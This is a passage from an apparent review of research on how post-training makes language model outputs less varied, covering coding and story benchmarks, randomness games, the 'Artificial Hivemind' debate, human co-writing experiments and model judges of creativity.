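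On MBPP, a set of short programming problems, the average distance between all answers fell from 0.291 in the base model to 0.089 in Think. Among correct answers, it fell from 0.196 to 0.064. The drop among correct answers was 65% as large as the drop among all answers, so about a third of the lost variety came from eliminating wrong answers.

According to the paper's text, 38% of the loss of variety on MBPP remains among correct answers, as does 83.4% of the loss on IFEval, the test of following precise instructions. The scores in its appendix imply higher figures, 62% to 65% for MBPP and 91% to 95% for IFEval, depending on the model. By both sets of figures, most of the loss on IFEval came from correct answers becoming more alike, but for MBPP only the appendix scores support that conclusion. In a separate comparison of correct MBPP programs, the average difference in structure also fell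 substantially, from 0.93 to 0.59 in Think and 0.69 in Instruct.

On HumanEval, by contrast, less than 10% of the loss of variety remained when only correct programs were counted. For the three mathematics tasks, the paper reports that 57% to 64% remained. All these comparisons are rough because a problem counts only if the model solved it at least twice. The base model solved fewer problems, so its scores probably come from easier ones.

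Less variety among correct answers can reduce the benefit of sampling several answers and taking a majority vote. Voting over 16 answers raised the base model's GSM8K score from 56.0% to 80.4%, but Think's only from 93.0% to 93.4%. Think had little room to improve, so a fairer comparison is between models of equal accuracy. On a set of algebra problems, an RL-Zero model and Think without its reasoning both solved about 49% on the first attempt. The RL-Zero model's correct answers were twice as varied, and voting raised its score by 15 percentage points, compared with 7 for Think without reasoning.

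### Better stories that resemble each other

No program can filter out the failed stories. The base model's 16 stories for each prompt amounted to 6.9 effective answers on average, compared with about 2.6 for each of the two finished models. But GPT-4.1 mini chose the finished models' stories over the base model's in more than 97% of comparisons.

Both results can be true, because a judge who compares one story from each model doesn't see that the tuned model's other 15 stories are much the same. Even if the judge's taste is reliable, which is far from certain for creative writing, the comparison measures the quality of single stories, not how much a model's stories vary.

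Most of the improvement came with SFT. After that stage, Instruct's stories already won 93.1% of comparisons and amounted to 3.2 effective answers. DPO and reinforcement learning raised the win rate by 4 percentage points and lowered the number of effective answers by another 0.6. The higher win rate might be worth the lost variety to someone who wants a single good story, but perhaps not to someone looking for ideas.

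The stories' wording became more varied even as their content became more similar. A score for distinct word sequences rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in Think. The base model's low score may partly reflect repetitive text, in which case some of its stories were not worth keeping. A program that detects contradictions found almost as many between Think's stories as between the base model's, so the plots still differed in their details.

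The losses were also large on PRISM, a set of conversations about contested topics, where the effective number of answers fell from 4.6 to 1.6. Karouzos and colleagues caution that they cannot tell from their measures which viewpoints disappeared, because a model could phrase one opinion in many ways or express several opinions in similar language.

### Random choices and original poems

Some tasks require unpredictable answers. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) compared the Llama 3.1 base models with Meta's own tuned version and with Tülu 3 after SFT, after DPO and after its full training. When asked for a random whole number from 0 to 10, the tuned models strongly favoured 7, as people often do. The base models also chose 7 most often, but by a much smaller margin.

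Asking for ten numbers in a row made the frequencies more even, and some of the larger tuned models came closer to equal frequencies than their base model did. But they did so by avoiding repeats, which can make a list look more varied without making it more random. All the tuned models most often produced a sequence with no repeated number, which would happen by chance only about once in 650 sequences. Base models most often repeated three numbers, as a random process does.

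West and Potts also had the models play games against a program that had access to the probability of each move the model might make. In rock paper scissors, the program could exploit any move the model chose more often than the others. In hide and seek, it searched the place where the model was most likely to hide. For the 70-billion-parameter models, the table gives the percentage of rounds the model won minus the percentage it lost.

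| Player | Rock paper scissors | Hide and seek |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random play | 0.0 | 71.4 |
| Base model | −15.0 | 51.0 |
| Tülu 3 after SFT | −21.3 | 6.2 |
| Tülu 3 after DPO | −34.0 | −30.2 |
| Tülu 3 after full training | −33.6 | −33.6 |
| Meta's tuned model | −50.1 | −38.0 |

SFT and DPO both made the models easier to predict. A model that can run a program could avoid the problem by using a random number generator, so it may matter little in practice. But a predictable player loses the games more often, so the effect goes beyond style.

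The evidence about creativity is more limited. West and Potts asked the base model and two tuned models for four-line poems on everyday topics, then had people compare 15 poems on each of four topics. On all four topics, the poem judged most original came from the base model, but the one judged most pleasant never did. Overall preference correlated with pleasantness (0.34) but hardly at all with originality (−0.08).

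If typical raters choose this way, preference training would do little to reward original poems. But there were only four contests, and each counted only the winning poem. The base model's poems had a median rank of 10.5 out of 15 for overall preference, so it may have written many poor poems as well as the most original ones.

### Whether variety can return after training

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changes made when a model is in use cannot restore its variety. They stopped the Think models from reasoning by starting each response with an empty reasoning section. On most tasks, this changed variety very little and made the answers worse. Accuracy fell by 18 percentage points on GSM8K and by 32 on HumanEval.

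The paper's own summarising scores contradict the claim that variety never recovered. The table compares the base model with the finished Think model. The last two columns show how often a judging model preferred Think's summary to a reference summary.

| Summaries | Distance, base | Distance, with reasoning | Distance, no reasoning | Wins, with reasoning | Wins, no reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
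| Reddit posts | 0.353 | 0.161 | 0.323 | 38.2% | 12.5% |
| CNN and Daily Mail news | 0.279 | 0.091 | 0.220 | 97.8% | 49.6% |
| BBC news (XSum) | 0.451 | 0.092 | 0.167 | 96.0% | 73.9% |

Much of the restored variety may have come from bad summaries, especially for the Reddit posts. The XSum result is more encouraging because Think's summaries without reasoning were nearly twice as varied as before and still won far more often than the base model's, which won 26.7% of the time.

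Removing the chain of thought is only one way to change how a model answers. The researchers did not ask for several different answers in one request, as verbalized sampling does. That method recovered about two thirds of a base model's variety in another experiment. *Test-Time Scaling for Open-Ended Reasoning at Small Model Scale* (2026) found that changing the randomness of sampling did not recover variety in small tuned models, but it did not test different prompts, which might still recover it.

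Sufficiently one-sided training can make a model hard to redirect, even with explicit instructions. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, trained models to favour one side of a cultural disagreement, such as individualism over collectivism. The training questions described everyday decisions with two reasonable options. With SFT, the models soon chose the favoured side on nearly all new questions. As training continued, they became worse at choosing the other side when told to. The same happened with DPO and RLHF, and faster when the KL penalty was weaker.

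The models rarely refused the instruction outright. More often they could no longer tell which option matched the requested view. When Dierking and colleagues trained them only to recognise the matching option, the models regained much of their ability to follow the instruction, while their default preference stayed largely the same. Some models could still argue for the other side in their own words after they had stopped choosing it from two options, but this ability later declined. The training was deliberately extreme, so these results are a warning about what strong pressure can do but do not estimate what has happened to released models.

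### Larger models, narrower stories

Larger models might keep more variety because they learn from the same text in more detail. Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, using base and tuned versions of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The models wrote stories beginning "Once upon a time", and another model labelled each story's location, genre, main character's name and five other features. If every story took place in a forest, the variety score for location would be zero.

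Story variety increased with size in the base models but generally decreased with size in the tuned models. Asking for several stories in the same conversation made the tuned models' stories more varied, though still less varied than the base models'. With that prompt, variety in the tuned Llama models stayed roughly constant as size increased, so the decline does not occur with every prompt.

Springer and colleagues suggest that larger models fit the SFT examples more closely and so reproduce their narrow range of content more faithfully. In the team's own training runs, models that fitted the examples better wrote less varied answers, and adding more examples reduced variety further. The released tuned models had also undergone other kinds of post-training, so the explanation is better supported for the team's own runs than for the trend among released models.

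Their proposed remedy separates what an answer is about from how the model writes it. During pretraining, they put a short note before each document listing its topic, characters and other features. During SFT, they include similar notes in the examples but exclude them from the loss, so the model learns how to answer without learning the examples' narrow choice of subjects. When someone asks for a story, the model first writes a note and then follows it. In a 2.5-billion-parameter model, the method closed about 85% of the gap in variety between ordinary SFT and the base model. It can't repair an existing model because it requires adding the notes during pretraining.

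### Training toward the range of human answers

The base model, though a convenient standard for comparison, already produces less varied text than people do. *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?* (2026) found that continuations by Olmo 3 7B were 12% less varied than the original text when the model sampled from its full probability distribution, and 33% less varied when it always chose the most likely next token.

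Skobelev and colleagues compared models with people, using the chance that two answers to the same question match. Suppose people split evenly between two options, so two randomly chosen people agree half the time. If a model picks one option 90% of the time, two of its answers match 82% of the time. Dividing 82% by 50% gives a ratio of 1.64. A ratio above 1 means the model's answers are too alike, and a ratio below 1 means they are too varied.

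The researchers tested four small tuned models on three large opinion surveys, giving each model a question and a description of a demographic group. Three of the models started with median ratios between 1.61 and 2.92, while the fourth, Qwen3.5-2B, started close to 1. The researchers then used SFT to train the models on people's actual answers. After about 3,000 examples, the median ratio was within 10% of 1 for every model on every survey. Training on only a small amount of data could move the ratio further from 1, as when Qwen3.5-2B's ratio on one survey rose to 2.22 before it came back down.

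The method also reduced variety where it was too high. On programming problems, the two Qwen models initially wrote programs that varied more than people's, while the two Gemma models wrote programs that varied less. Training on accepted human solutions moved all four models closer to the human level.

The SFT loss explains why more data can narrow a model in one experiment and widen it in another. It rewards a model for matching the spread of answers in the examples, whatever that spread is. If $p$ is the distribution of human answers and $q$ is the model's, Skobelev and colleagues prove that

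$$|C(p) - C(q)| \le \sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}[p\,\|\,q]}$$

where $C$ is the chance that two answers match. If the divergence is 0.01, the two chances can differ by at most 0.1. Springer and colleagues' examples covered a narrow range of content, and fitting them better made the model narrower. The surveys contained many people's answers to the same question, and fitting them better brought back the disagreement. Human-written examples can therefore either narrow or widen a model's range, and a dataset with one polished answer per prompt gives the model little direct evidence of how much good answers can differ.

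SFT can increase one kind of variety without bringing others up to the human level. In *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (2026), SFT on human-written feedback for student essays widened the range of teaching approaches in a model's comments. But the comments used fewer different words than the human ones and repeated three-word phrases three to four times as often. The model also overused some of what it had learned, asking questions in 41.5% of its comments, compared with 27% of the training examples.

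Training a model to match human variety may also have side effects on other tasks. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, trained a 1-billion-parameter model to match the spread of 100 people's answers to questions from the game show *Family Feud*. The model came somewhat closer to the human spread on new questions but lost some of its ability at creative tasks.

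## How alike the answers of released chat models are

Most leading developers don't release their base models or the copies saved between training stages, so outside researchers can usually study only the finished chat models. They can ask many models the same open-ended question many times and measure how similar the answers are. These surveys can cover far more models than a comparison of training stages can, but they don't show why the answers are similar.

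### Seventy models and one hundred questions

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected about 26,000 open-ended requests that people had made to GPT-4, such as asking for a joke, a company motto or a tip for managing a team. They chose 100 of these and had more than 70 chat models answer each one 50 times.

The answers were compared as vectors, as in the Olmo 3 tests, but the scores here are similarities, which equal one minus the distance used there. Randomly paired answers from the whole collection scored between 0.1 and 0.2. When a single model answered the same question 50 times, the similarity between its answers averaged above 0.8 in 79% of cases.

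That figure is for 25 of the largest or strongest models. It was 70% for the full list, because small models repeated themselves less. Qwen2.5-72B exceeded 0.8 on 74% of questions, while the version with half a billion parameters did on 24%. This fits Springer and colleagues' finding that larger tuned models wrote less varied stories. However, Jiang and colleagues did not study quality, and a small model's answers may vary partly because more of them are bad.

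Answers from different models were also similar, with an average similarity between 0.71 and 0.82 depending on the pair of models. Two Qwen models wrote exactly the same motto for a self-help page: "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

Some of the 100 questions have fewer reasonable answers than others. When people judged how many reasonable answers each question had, 19% of their ratings were for fewer than three and 35% for more than 20. But this explains little of the similarity between the models' answers, which averaged 0.800 for questions that at least one person thought had more than 20 reasonable answers and 0.837 for the rest. Rewording a question also made little difference. Answers to the same wording had an average similarity of 0.821, compared with 0.781 when one answer was to the original question and the other to a paraphrase.

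### Time is a river

The survey's main example was a request for a metaphor about time. The paper, as published in 2025, reported that 1,250 answers from 25 models formed "just two primary clusters", a large one in which time was a river and a smaller one in which it was a weaver.

In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) tested that description. They asked 15 mostly newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google for metaphors about time and 11 other topics. They also reanalysed original answers that Jiang and colleagues had shared from 43 open models.

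The two clusters appeared in a plot that reduced high-dimensional vectors to two dimensions. In the new data, such a plot captured only 25% to 41% of the variation. When Schaeffer and colleagues used many more dimensions, one clustering method found 22 to 41 clusters per topic and two others found 4 to 23. But the number depends heavily on the method and the data. On samples of the original answers as large as the new set, the first method found 16 to 18 clusters, while the other two found no more than three.

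Clusters of vectors also don't necessarily correspond to different ideas. To count ideas more directly, the researchers had Claude Fable 5 read the 750 new answers about time and record what each one compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of them, a sculptor in 18.4%, a pickpocket in 16.4% and a weaver in 13.6%. These shares add up to more than 100% because some answers listed several metaphors. Of the 617 answers that gave only one, 85.1% used the river. In the original answers, the river appeared in 90.2% and weaving in 3.3%.

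The two-cluster description was wrong, but correcting it hardly makes the models look more original. One metaphor, time as a river, was far more common than any other. The answers could still form many clusters because the models made 49 different points about time with that metaphor alone.

Time was also an unusually favourable example. In a separate test, Claude Fable 5 assigned one main idea to each of 100 answers per topic, and the researchers repeated this with a second sample. The table shows the average results for five of the 12 topics. The effective number of ideas works like the effective number of answers in the Vendi score, but leaves out ideas that appeared in fewer than ten answers.

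| Topic | Share of answers with the most common idea | Effective number of ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Change | 71.5% | 1.6 |
| Time | 68.0% | 1.6 |
| Love | 41.0% | 3.3 |
| Hope | 24.0% | 4.4 |
| Nature | 23.0% | 4.9 |

### How similar different ideas look

The 0.1 to 0.2 for random pairs is a low baseline for judging a similarity of 0.8, because most random pairs answer different questions, such as one about a new religion and one about oxygen in the atmosphere. Two people who answered the same question in the same language would also score well above that baseline, even if they had nothing else in common.

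To get a fairer baseline, Schaeffer and colleagues therefore compared original answers to the same question that expressed different ideas, such as one metaphor about a river and another about a thief. The median similarity was 0.70 when they identified different ideas by having a language model label the answers, and 0.72 when they did so by grouping the vectors into clusters.

| Pairs of answers to the same question | Similarity above 0.7 | Similarity above 0.8 |
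|---|---|---|
| Different ideas, according to a language model | 54% | 20% |
| Different clusters of vectors | 61% | 32% |
| All pairs, as reported in the original survey | 81% | 61.2% |

The last row comes from a test with min-p sampling, which is meant to make answers more varied. Schaeffer and colleagues report that the survey's ordinary sampling gave figures at least as high.

A pair can therefore have a similarity score above 0.8 without repeating an idea. If one pair shares an idea and another doesn't, the first scores higher only about 73% of the time.

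Some of the original effect remains under the stricter comparison, since the survey's pairs scored above 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas. This is good evidence that models repeat ideas, but not that they repeat them more than people would. The stricter baseline excludes repetition, whereas any real group of writers would sometimes have the same idea, so their answers would also score above it.

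Another of the survey's measures has a similar problem. For each question, Jiang and colleagues took the 50 most similar of the 1,250 answers from 25 models, and found that they came from about eight models on average. They would all come from one model if every model's answers were unlike every other model's, and from about 22 if the models were interchangeable, since the 50 would then be like a random draw. Nobody has measured the equivalent number for 25 human writers.

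### Asking for a less obvious answer

Jiang and colleagues found that most answers were still alike with min-p sampling. They concluded that developers need to change training to preserve variety, and argued that users shouldn't have to find the right settings themselves. Schaeffer and colleagues object that the failure of one sampling method is weak evidence against other remedies. They also reanalyzed human ratings collected by min-p's inventors and found no sign that the method increases variety.

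A further experiment tested five new wordings of the request for a metaphor on the same 15 models and 12 topics. The most effective wording told the model it was a poet who is known for startling imagery and avoids clichés. The average distance between answers, pooled across models, rose from 0.34 to 0.44. The answers were also about a quarter shorter, so the increase didn't come from writing more.

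It is less clear how many new ideas this produced. With the new wording, the share of answers with the most common idea fell from 39% to 18%, but the share that the labelling model could not place under any common idea rose from 20% to around 40%. The unplaced answers could be original ideas or hard to classify. Among answers the model could place, the most common idea's share fell from 48% to 34%. The effective number of ideas rose from 3.3 to 4.0, a change small enough to be due to chance.

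The researchers did not measure whether the new metaphors were good. Each model's answers varied more, but the models' average answers moved no further apart by the same distance measure, so the models as a group still covered much the same range.

The experiment shows that the less common metaphors remain available even though they are rare in ordinary answers, which agrees with the results of verbalized sampling. It doesn't show that each model can still write everything its base model could. With the ordinary request, most of the rarer metaphors for time came from five models that tended to offer a list of options, and Schaeffer and colleagues did not test whether the other ten could produce the same ones.

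### Scoring answers when tastes differ

The models that score answers during training could make chat models' answers more alike if they score one good answer higher than others that people like just as much. Jiang and colleagues had 25 people rate each of 750 answers on a five-point scale. They compared the average ratings with scores from six reward models, four language models acting as judges, and 56 language models whose probabilities for the answers served as scores.

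The scores matched human ratings less well among answers that people had rated as similar in quality, and among answers on which people disagreed most. A second set of ratings, in which people compared pairs of answers, gave the same results. Jiang and colleagues argue that reward models give different scores to answers that people consider equally good, which leads training to overvalue some of them.

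That could well happen, but the drop in agreement is weak evidence for it. Correlations usually fall when researchers keep only items with similar ratings, because the remaining differences are small and due more to chance. The second comparison has the same problem, because answers that people disagree about also tend to have average ratings near the middle of the scale. The result also doesn't show that reward models score *familiar* answers higher. Zhang and colleagues' analysis of typicality bias is more direct evidence of that.

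### Four possible causes

The similarity could come from shared pretraining text, from training on one another's answers, from the questions themselves or from post-training. Separating these causes would require answers to the same questions from people and from each model's base version.

Neither paper has these controls. Jiang and colleagues tested only chat models and left base models to future work. The people in their study rated answers but didn't write any. Jiang and colleagues say that their survey doesn't establish what causes the similarity and that the contrast between rivers and weavers may be an oversimplification. Schaeffer and colleagues also tested only chat models. They tried to collect human answers to three prompts, but stopped because they suspected that language models had written most of the answers.

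The controls matter because even a model that imitated human writing perfectly might compare time to a river very often. People have used that metaphor since at least Heraclitus.

Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, provide some of the missing evidence about base models. They gave the same 100 questions to two Olmo 3 and two Tülu 3 models after each stage of post-training. After SFT, the average similarity between answers was already above 0.7 for most questions, and DPO and RLVR raised it only modestly.

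To see whether SFT creates dominant answers or reveals existing ones, they fine-tuned the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on 950 examples from the LIMA dataset and 30 examples of metaphors. None of the metaphors concerned the five test topics or used the comparisons they expected for those topics. The tuned model still had a dominant comparison for four of the five topics. Adding one example that used a topic's dominant comparison raised that comparison's share to between 48% and 92% of answers. Adding one example that compared time to a sandwich had no such effect, and the model's most common comparison for time was still a river, at 48%.

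Fortier and colleagues' experiment is good evidence that SFT can bring out a cliché that its examples never mention. Their conclusion that SFT can amplify a favourite but can't introduce one is too strong, because in their own data the model learned an implausible metaphor for time once the roughly one thousand examples included just five to seven copies of it.

They also report that base models favour particular metaphors when given certain prompts, even without any tuning. But the finished Olmo 3 Think and Instruct models gave far less varied answers than their base model, so post-training may still be partly responsible. Pretraining seems to supply many of the favourites, and post-training makes the model choose them more often.

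There is less evidence about copying between models. Jiang and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3's answers had a similarity of 0.82 to those of a Qwen model and 0.81 to those of GPT-4o, and suggest shared data or contamination with synthetic text as possible reasons. Developers often train on answers from other companies' models, as Nvidia did for Nemotron 3 Ultra. But Jiang and colleagues could not test how much this contributes to the similarity, because the training data of many of the models is secret.

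The best evidence here for comparing models with people comes from much simpler questions. *The One-Word Census* counts exact matches between one-word answers from 105 models, including releases as recent as GPT-6.1, which avoids the problem of measuring similarity. Asked to name a tree, the models said "oak" 95% of the time. Asked to pick any word at all, they chose "serendipity" 46% of the time. In 18 of the 20 categories with existing data on what people name, the models' answers were more concentrated than people's.

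The top answer in a category had an average share of 63%. That share would have been 12% if the models had picked from the same set of answers in proportion to each word's frequency in ordinary text, so word frequency alone doesn't explain how alike the answers were. Pretraining could still be the source, because a word's overall frequency differs from how often people give it as an example of a tree or a vegetable.

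The differences between models in *The One-Word Census* also suggest that post-training affects how predictable a model's answers are. Models from leading American companies gave the most predictable answers, while the answers of models tuned by hobbyists or to play a character were, on average, about half as likely to match those of other models. The models in these groups also differ in size and training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of post-training. When the most unusual models had to give their single most probable answer each time, most of them gave more common answers. Their most probable answers were largely the same as other models', and they differed mainly in how often they gave a different one.

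## Studies with human writers and readers

Experiments with people can supply the human comparison that surveys of chat models lack. They can measure how creative a piece of writing seems to readers and how much pieces differ from one another. Creativity ratings can rise while variety falls, because a model that gives every writer the same good idea improves each story but makes the stories more alike.

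### Writing alone, with a base model or with a tuned model

Padmakumar and He (2023), in *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, separated the effect of tuning from that of AI help in general. They hired 38 writers, who produced 300 short argumentative essays on ten topics. A third of the essays came from people working alone, a third from people using the base model GPT-3, and a third from people using a version of InstructGPT. Writers with a model could press a key to see five continuations. They accepted suggestions from the two models about equally often, and each model wrote roughly a third of the text in the essays it was used for.

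The researchers had another model summarise each essay as a list of key points. They then measured how much the wording of each list overlapped with the lists for other essays on the same topic, on a scale from 0 to 1. They also grouped similar key points and counted how many distinct points remained.

| Measure | Alone | With GPT-3 | With InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average overlap between essays | 0.154 | 0.158 | 0.166 |
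| Distinct key points | 79.2% | 77.9% | 73.8% |
| Distinct five-word phrases | 99.1% | 98.8% | 97.7% |

Essays written with InstructGPT overlapped with each other about 8% more than essays written alone. The differences in overlap and key points were statistically significant for InstructGPT but not for GPT-3. These results are probably less certain than the significance tests indicate, because the tests assumed the essays were independent, but the same 38 people wrote all of them.

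The repetition came from the model's text. InstructGPT's five suggestions overlapped with each other almost twice as much as GPT-3's did. The parts that people wrote themselves stayed as varied as before, so writers showed no sign of imitating the model, at least within a single session. Ratings of ten essays from each group showed no clear difference in quality, but that sample is too small to rule one out.

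This is the most direct evidence that post-training, and not just AI help, can make people's writing more alike. It doesn't show whether SFT or RLHF was responsible. This version of InstructGPT also had a newer base model than the GPT-3 in the experiment, so some of the difference may come from pretraining.

### Story ideas from GPT-4

In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people to write eight-sentence stories for teenagers and young adults. Some worked alone, some could ask GPT-4 for one story idea, and some could ask for up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories before learning whether the writers had access to AI.

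Access to one idea raised ratings of novelty by 5.4%, and access to five raised them by 8.1%. Ratings of usefulness, which covered a story's suitability for its audience and its prospects as a published book, rose by 3.7% and 9.0%. The gains went mainly to people who had done poorly on a test that asked them to name ten unrelated words. The best performers on that test wrote highly rated stories with or without AI.

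The stories also became more similar. On a 100-point scale, a story's similarity to the average of the others in its group rose by 0.87 points with one idea and by 0.72 with five. Both increases are about a tenth of the 8.1-point range among stories written without AI.

Unlike the essay experiment, this one only compares AI help with no AI help. GPT-4 was a tuned model, but nobody received ideas from its base version. The experiment also didn't test ideas from a single human adviser, which might have made the stories more similar too.

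*Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) extended the experiment with 300 plots by a model playing ten different characters. Stories based on those plots were about as varied as stories written without AI. The loss of variety may therefore come largely from giving everyone the same model with the same prompt. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) makes the related criticism that this research has covered only a few fixed combinations of models, tasks and users.

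Variety of ideas may fall further when models write without a human partner. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) cites three studies by Moon, Green and Kushlev, in which human-written essays added roughly two to eight times as much to the variety of ideas as GPT-4's essays.

### Imitating fifty authors

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) reports the most informative blind test of literary writing. The researchers recruited 28 writers from leading American creative-writing programmes to imitate 50 well-known authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie, in excerpts of up to 450 words. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions and 20 sample passages by each author. The researchers then fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors.

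The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers compared human and AI excerpts without knowing which was which. The table shows how often they chose the AI excerpt.

| Readers and question | Prompted models | Fine-tuned GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Trained writers, better writing | 27% | 58% |
| Trained writers, closer to the author's style | 29% | 74% |
| General readers, better writing | 57% | 70% |
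| General readers, closer to the author's style | 51% | 80% |

The percentages for prompted models are calculated from the paper's odds ratios, which make the differences look larger. For trained writers judging style, the odds ratio after fine-tuning was 8.16. This is the odds of choosing the AI excerpt divided by the odds of choosing the human one, so it equals the square of the ordinary odds and corresponds to the 74% in the table.

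Fine-tuning on an author's books turned prose that trained writers usually rejected into prose they slightly preferred. It also made the text much harder to detect as AI writing. A detection program flagged 97% of the excerpts produced by prompting but only 3% of those produced by fine-tuned models. This counts against the idea that SFT on human examples must make a model's writing generic. The style a model learns depends on whether those examples are one distinctive author's books or polished answers to everyday requests.

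The result depends on only 30 fine-tuned excerpts, one per author, each compared with three human versions. The prompted excerpts came from three models and covered more authors, so fine-tuning was not the only difference between the two columns. The task supplied the content of each excerpt and asked for imitation, which is a narrow test of originality. The study didn't measure variety.

General readers, unlike trained writers, already preferred the prompted models' writing, although they barely agreed with one another about individual pairs. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), lay judges mostly gave flow, clarity and organisation as their reasons, while trained writers discussed narrative voice, imagery and characters' inner lives. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) also links conflicting results in this field to differences between readers. If the people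 who supply preference data judge as the general readers did, RLHF will reward the kind of prose that trained writers dislike.

None of these comparisons included a base model. West and Potts ran four small poetry contests that did. The base model's poem was judged the most original in all four, but it was the overall favourite in only one.

### Research ideas before and after testing

Research ideas, unlike stories, can be tested by carrying them out. In an earlier blind study, experts rated ideas from a system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet as more novel than ideas from human researchers. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) then randomly assigned 43 researchers to carry out one of these ideas each, 19 from people and 24 from the AI system. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours each and wrote short papers, which 58 experts scored out of 10 without knowing where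 the ideas came from.

| Rating | Human ideas, before | AI ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.9 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 5.7 | 4.5 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.8 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 5.4 | 4.0 | 3.4 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on every measure. The human ideas' final lead was not statistically significant when each idea counted once, so the experiment doesn't prove that they were better. But it shows that experts can overrate an AI proposal, even for novelty, until they see the results.

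*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with newer models but without carrying out the ideas. Eleven reviewers read 96 AI proposals and 96 research papers from 2026. On a 100-point scale, the papers averaged 49.5 overall and the proposals 38.5. The gap was 4 points for presentation and 20 for expected success. Proposals from the best model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, scored 46.9 overall and beat the papers on soundness, presentation and contribution.

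Two features of the test favour the papers. Reviewers guessed that 86% of the AI-generated proposals and 39% of the papers were written by AI, so any dislike of AI writing could have lowered the proposals' scores more. The papers also described work that people had thought worth finishing, whereas nobody had removed the proposals that wouldn't work.

Zhong and colleagues also had a model compare the problems, approaches and plans within large sets of proposals. In machine learning systems, one of their four research areas, the human papers scored 85 out of 100 for variety of ideas. Proposals by the model K2 Horizon scored 49 when it chose its own topics and 83 when the researchers assigned them. Those by Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite scored 17 when it chose its own topics and only 53 when it had assigned topics and could consult earlier proposals. As with the story plots, different instructions recovered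 some of the missing variety, but how much depended on the model.

Both studies compare tuned AI systems with people, so neither shows what SFT or RLHF contributed.

Experts also tend to prefer familiar ideas. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) had 6,749 scientists rate AI-generated hypotheses based on the scientists' own recent papers. When a hypothesis was closer to their own, scientists found it less novel but were more willing to adopt it. A hypothesis's perceived chance of being true also counted about two and a half times as much as its novelty. Favoring likely hypotheses is often sensible because they are less risky, but a model trained on such choices would learn to favor safe ideas.

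### Models as judges of creativity

Many studies use a model instead of people to judge creative work. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) compared human and model judges on 100 amateur stories and 100 stories by five models. Neither the people nor the judging model knew who had written each story.

People's creativity ratings did not differ significantly between the human stories, which averaged 3.16 out of 5, and the AI stories, which averaged 3.27. The judging model gave the human stories an average of 4.90 and every AI story a 5. It also scored the AI stories higher on all ten other qualities tested, including surprise, which people rated slightly higher on average in the human stories.

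Among the human stories, the rank correlation between the model's creativity scores and people's was 0.23. Without ties, this would mean the model and people ordered about 62% of pairs the same way, compared with 50% for guessing. The correlation for surprise was 0.01. The correlations were low partly because the model gave nearly everything top marks, which left little to rank. People's tastes also differ, so even a good judge could not match their ratings perfectly.

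Other tests have found better agreement between models and people. In *Why Large Language Models and Humans Converge and Diverge in Evaluating Creativity* (2026), Lyu, Kim and colleagues had six models and three trained people rate 1,103 human ideas for solving workplace and environmental problems. The models' average ratings correlated at 0.50 with the people's. Choosing between two stories may be easier than scoring each one. In *LitBench* (2025), Fein, Russo and colleagues found that the best general-purpose judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, matched human preferences between stories 73% of the time.

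Models do worse at judging research. For the three models that Bao and colleagues first tested, ratings correlated with scientists' ratings at no more than 0.35 on any quality. In *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026) found that model judges consistently rated AI-generated research questions as highly novel, but human experts disagreed.

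### Whether training changes a judge's taste

One possible explanation is that post-training makes a model prefer the same predictable writing that it learns to produce. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) tested this by having successive versions of two 7-billion-parameter models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, both write and judge stories. They measured a story's predictability by the probability that an unrelated base model gave to each of its tokens.

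OLMo-2 and Zephyr wrote more predictable stories after SFT and DPO. Surprisal per token, measured with an unrelated base model, fell by 7% to 9% for OLMo-2's stories and 24% to 25% for Zephyr's. But when trained judges chose the better of two stories, the estimated preference for the more predictable one grew by less than one percentage point in every judge. The experiment used only ten writing prompts, so it can't rule out growth of about 5 points for the pairs that differed most.

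Training made the judges more sensitive to a story's length and to the order in which the two stories appeared. A basic check was whether they preferred a story to the same words in random order. When asked which was "more creative", every trained judge failed this check, though both base models passed it. Zephyr after SFT chose the scrambled version 87% of the time. When asked which was "better", all the judges passed.

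This experiment isolates the effects of SFT and DPO more cleanly than any of the studies with people, but it used small models and had no human readers. It suggests that a model's writing can become less varied without a matching change in which writing it prefers. A learned preference for predictable text therefore doesn't convincingly explain the perfect scores that Tutone and colleagues' judge gave to AI stories, although that judge was a different model.

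### What this means for claims based on model judges

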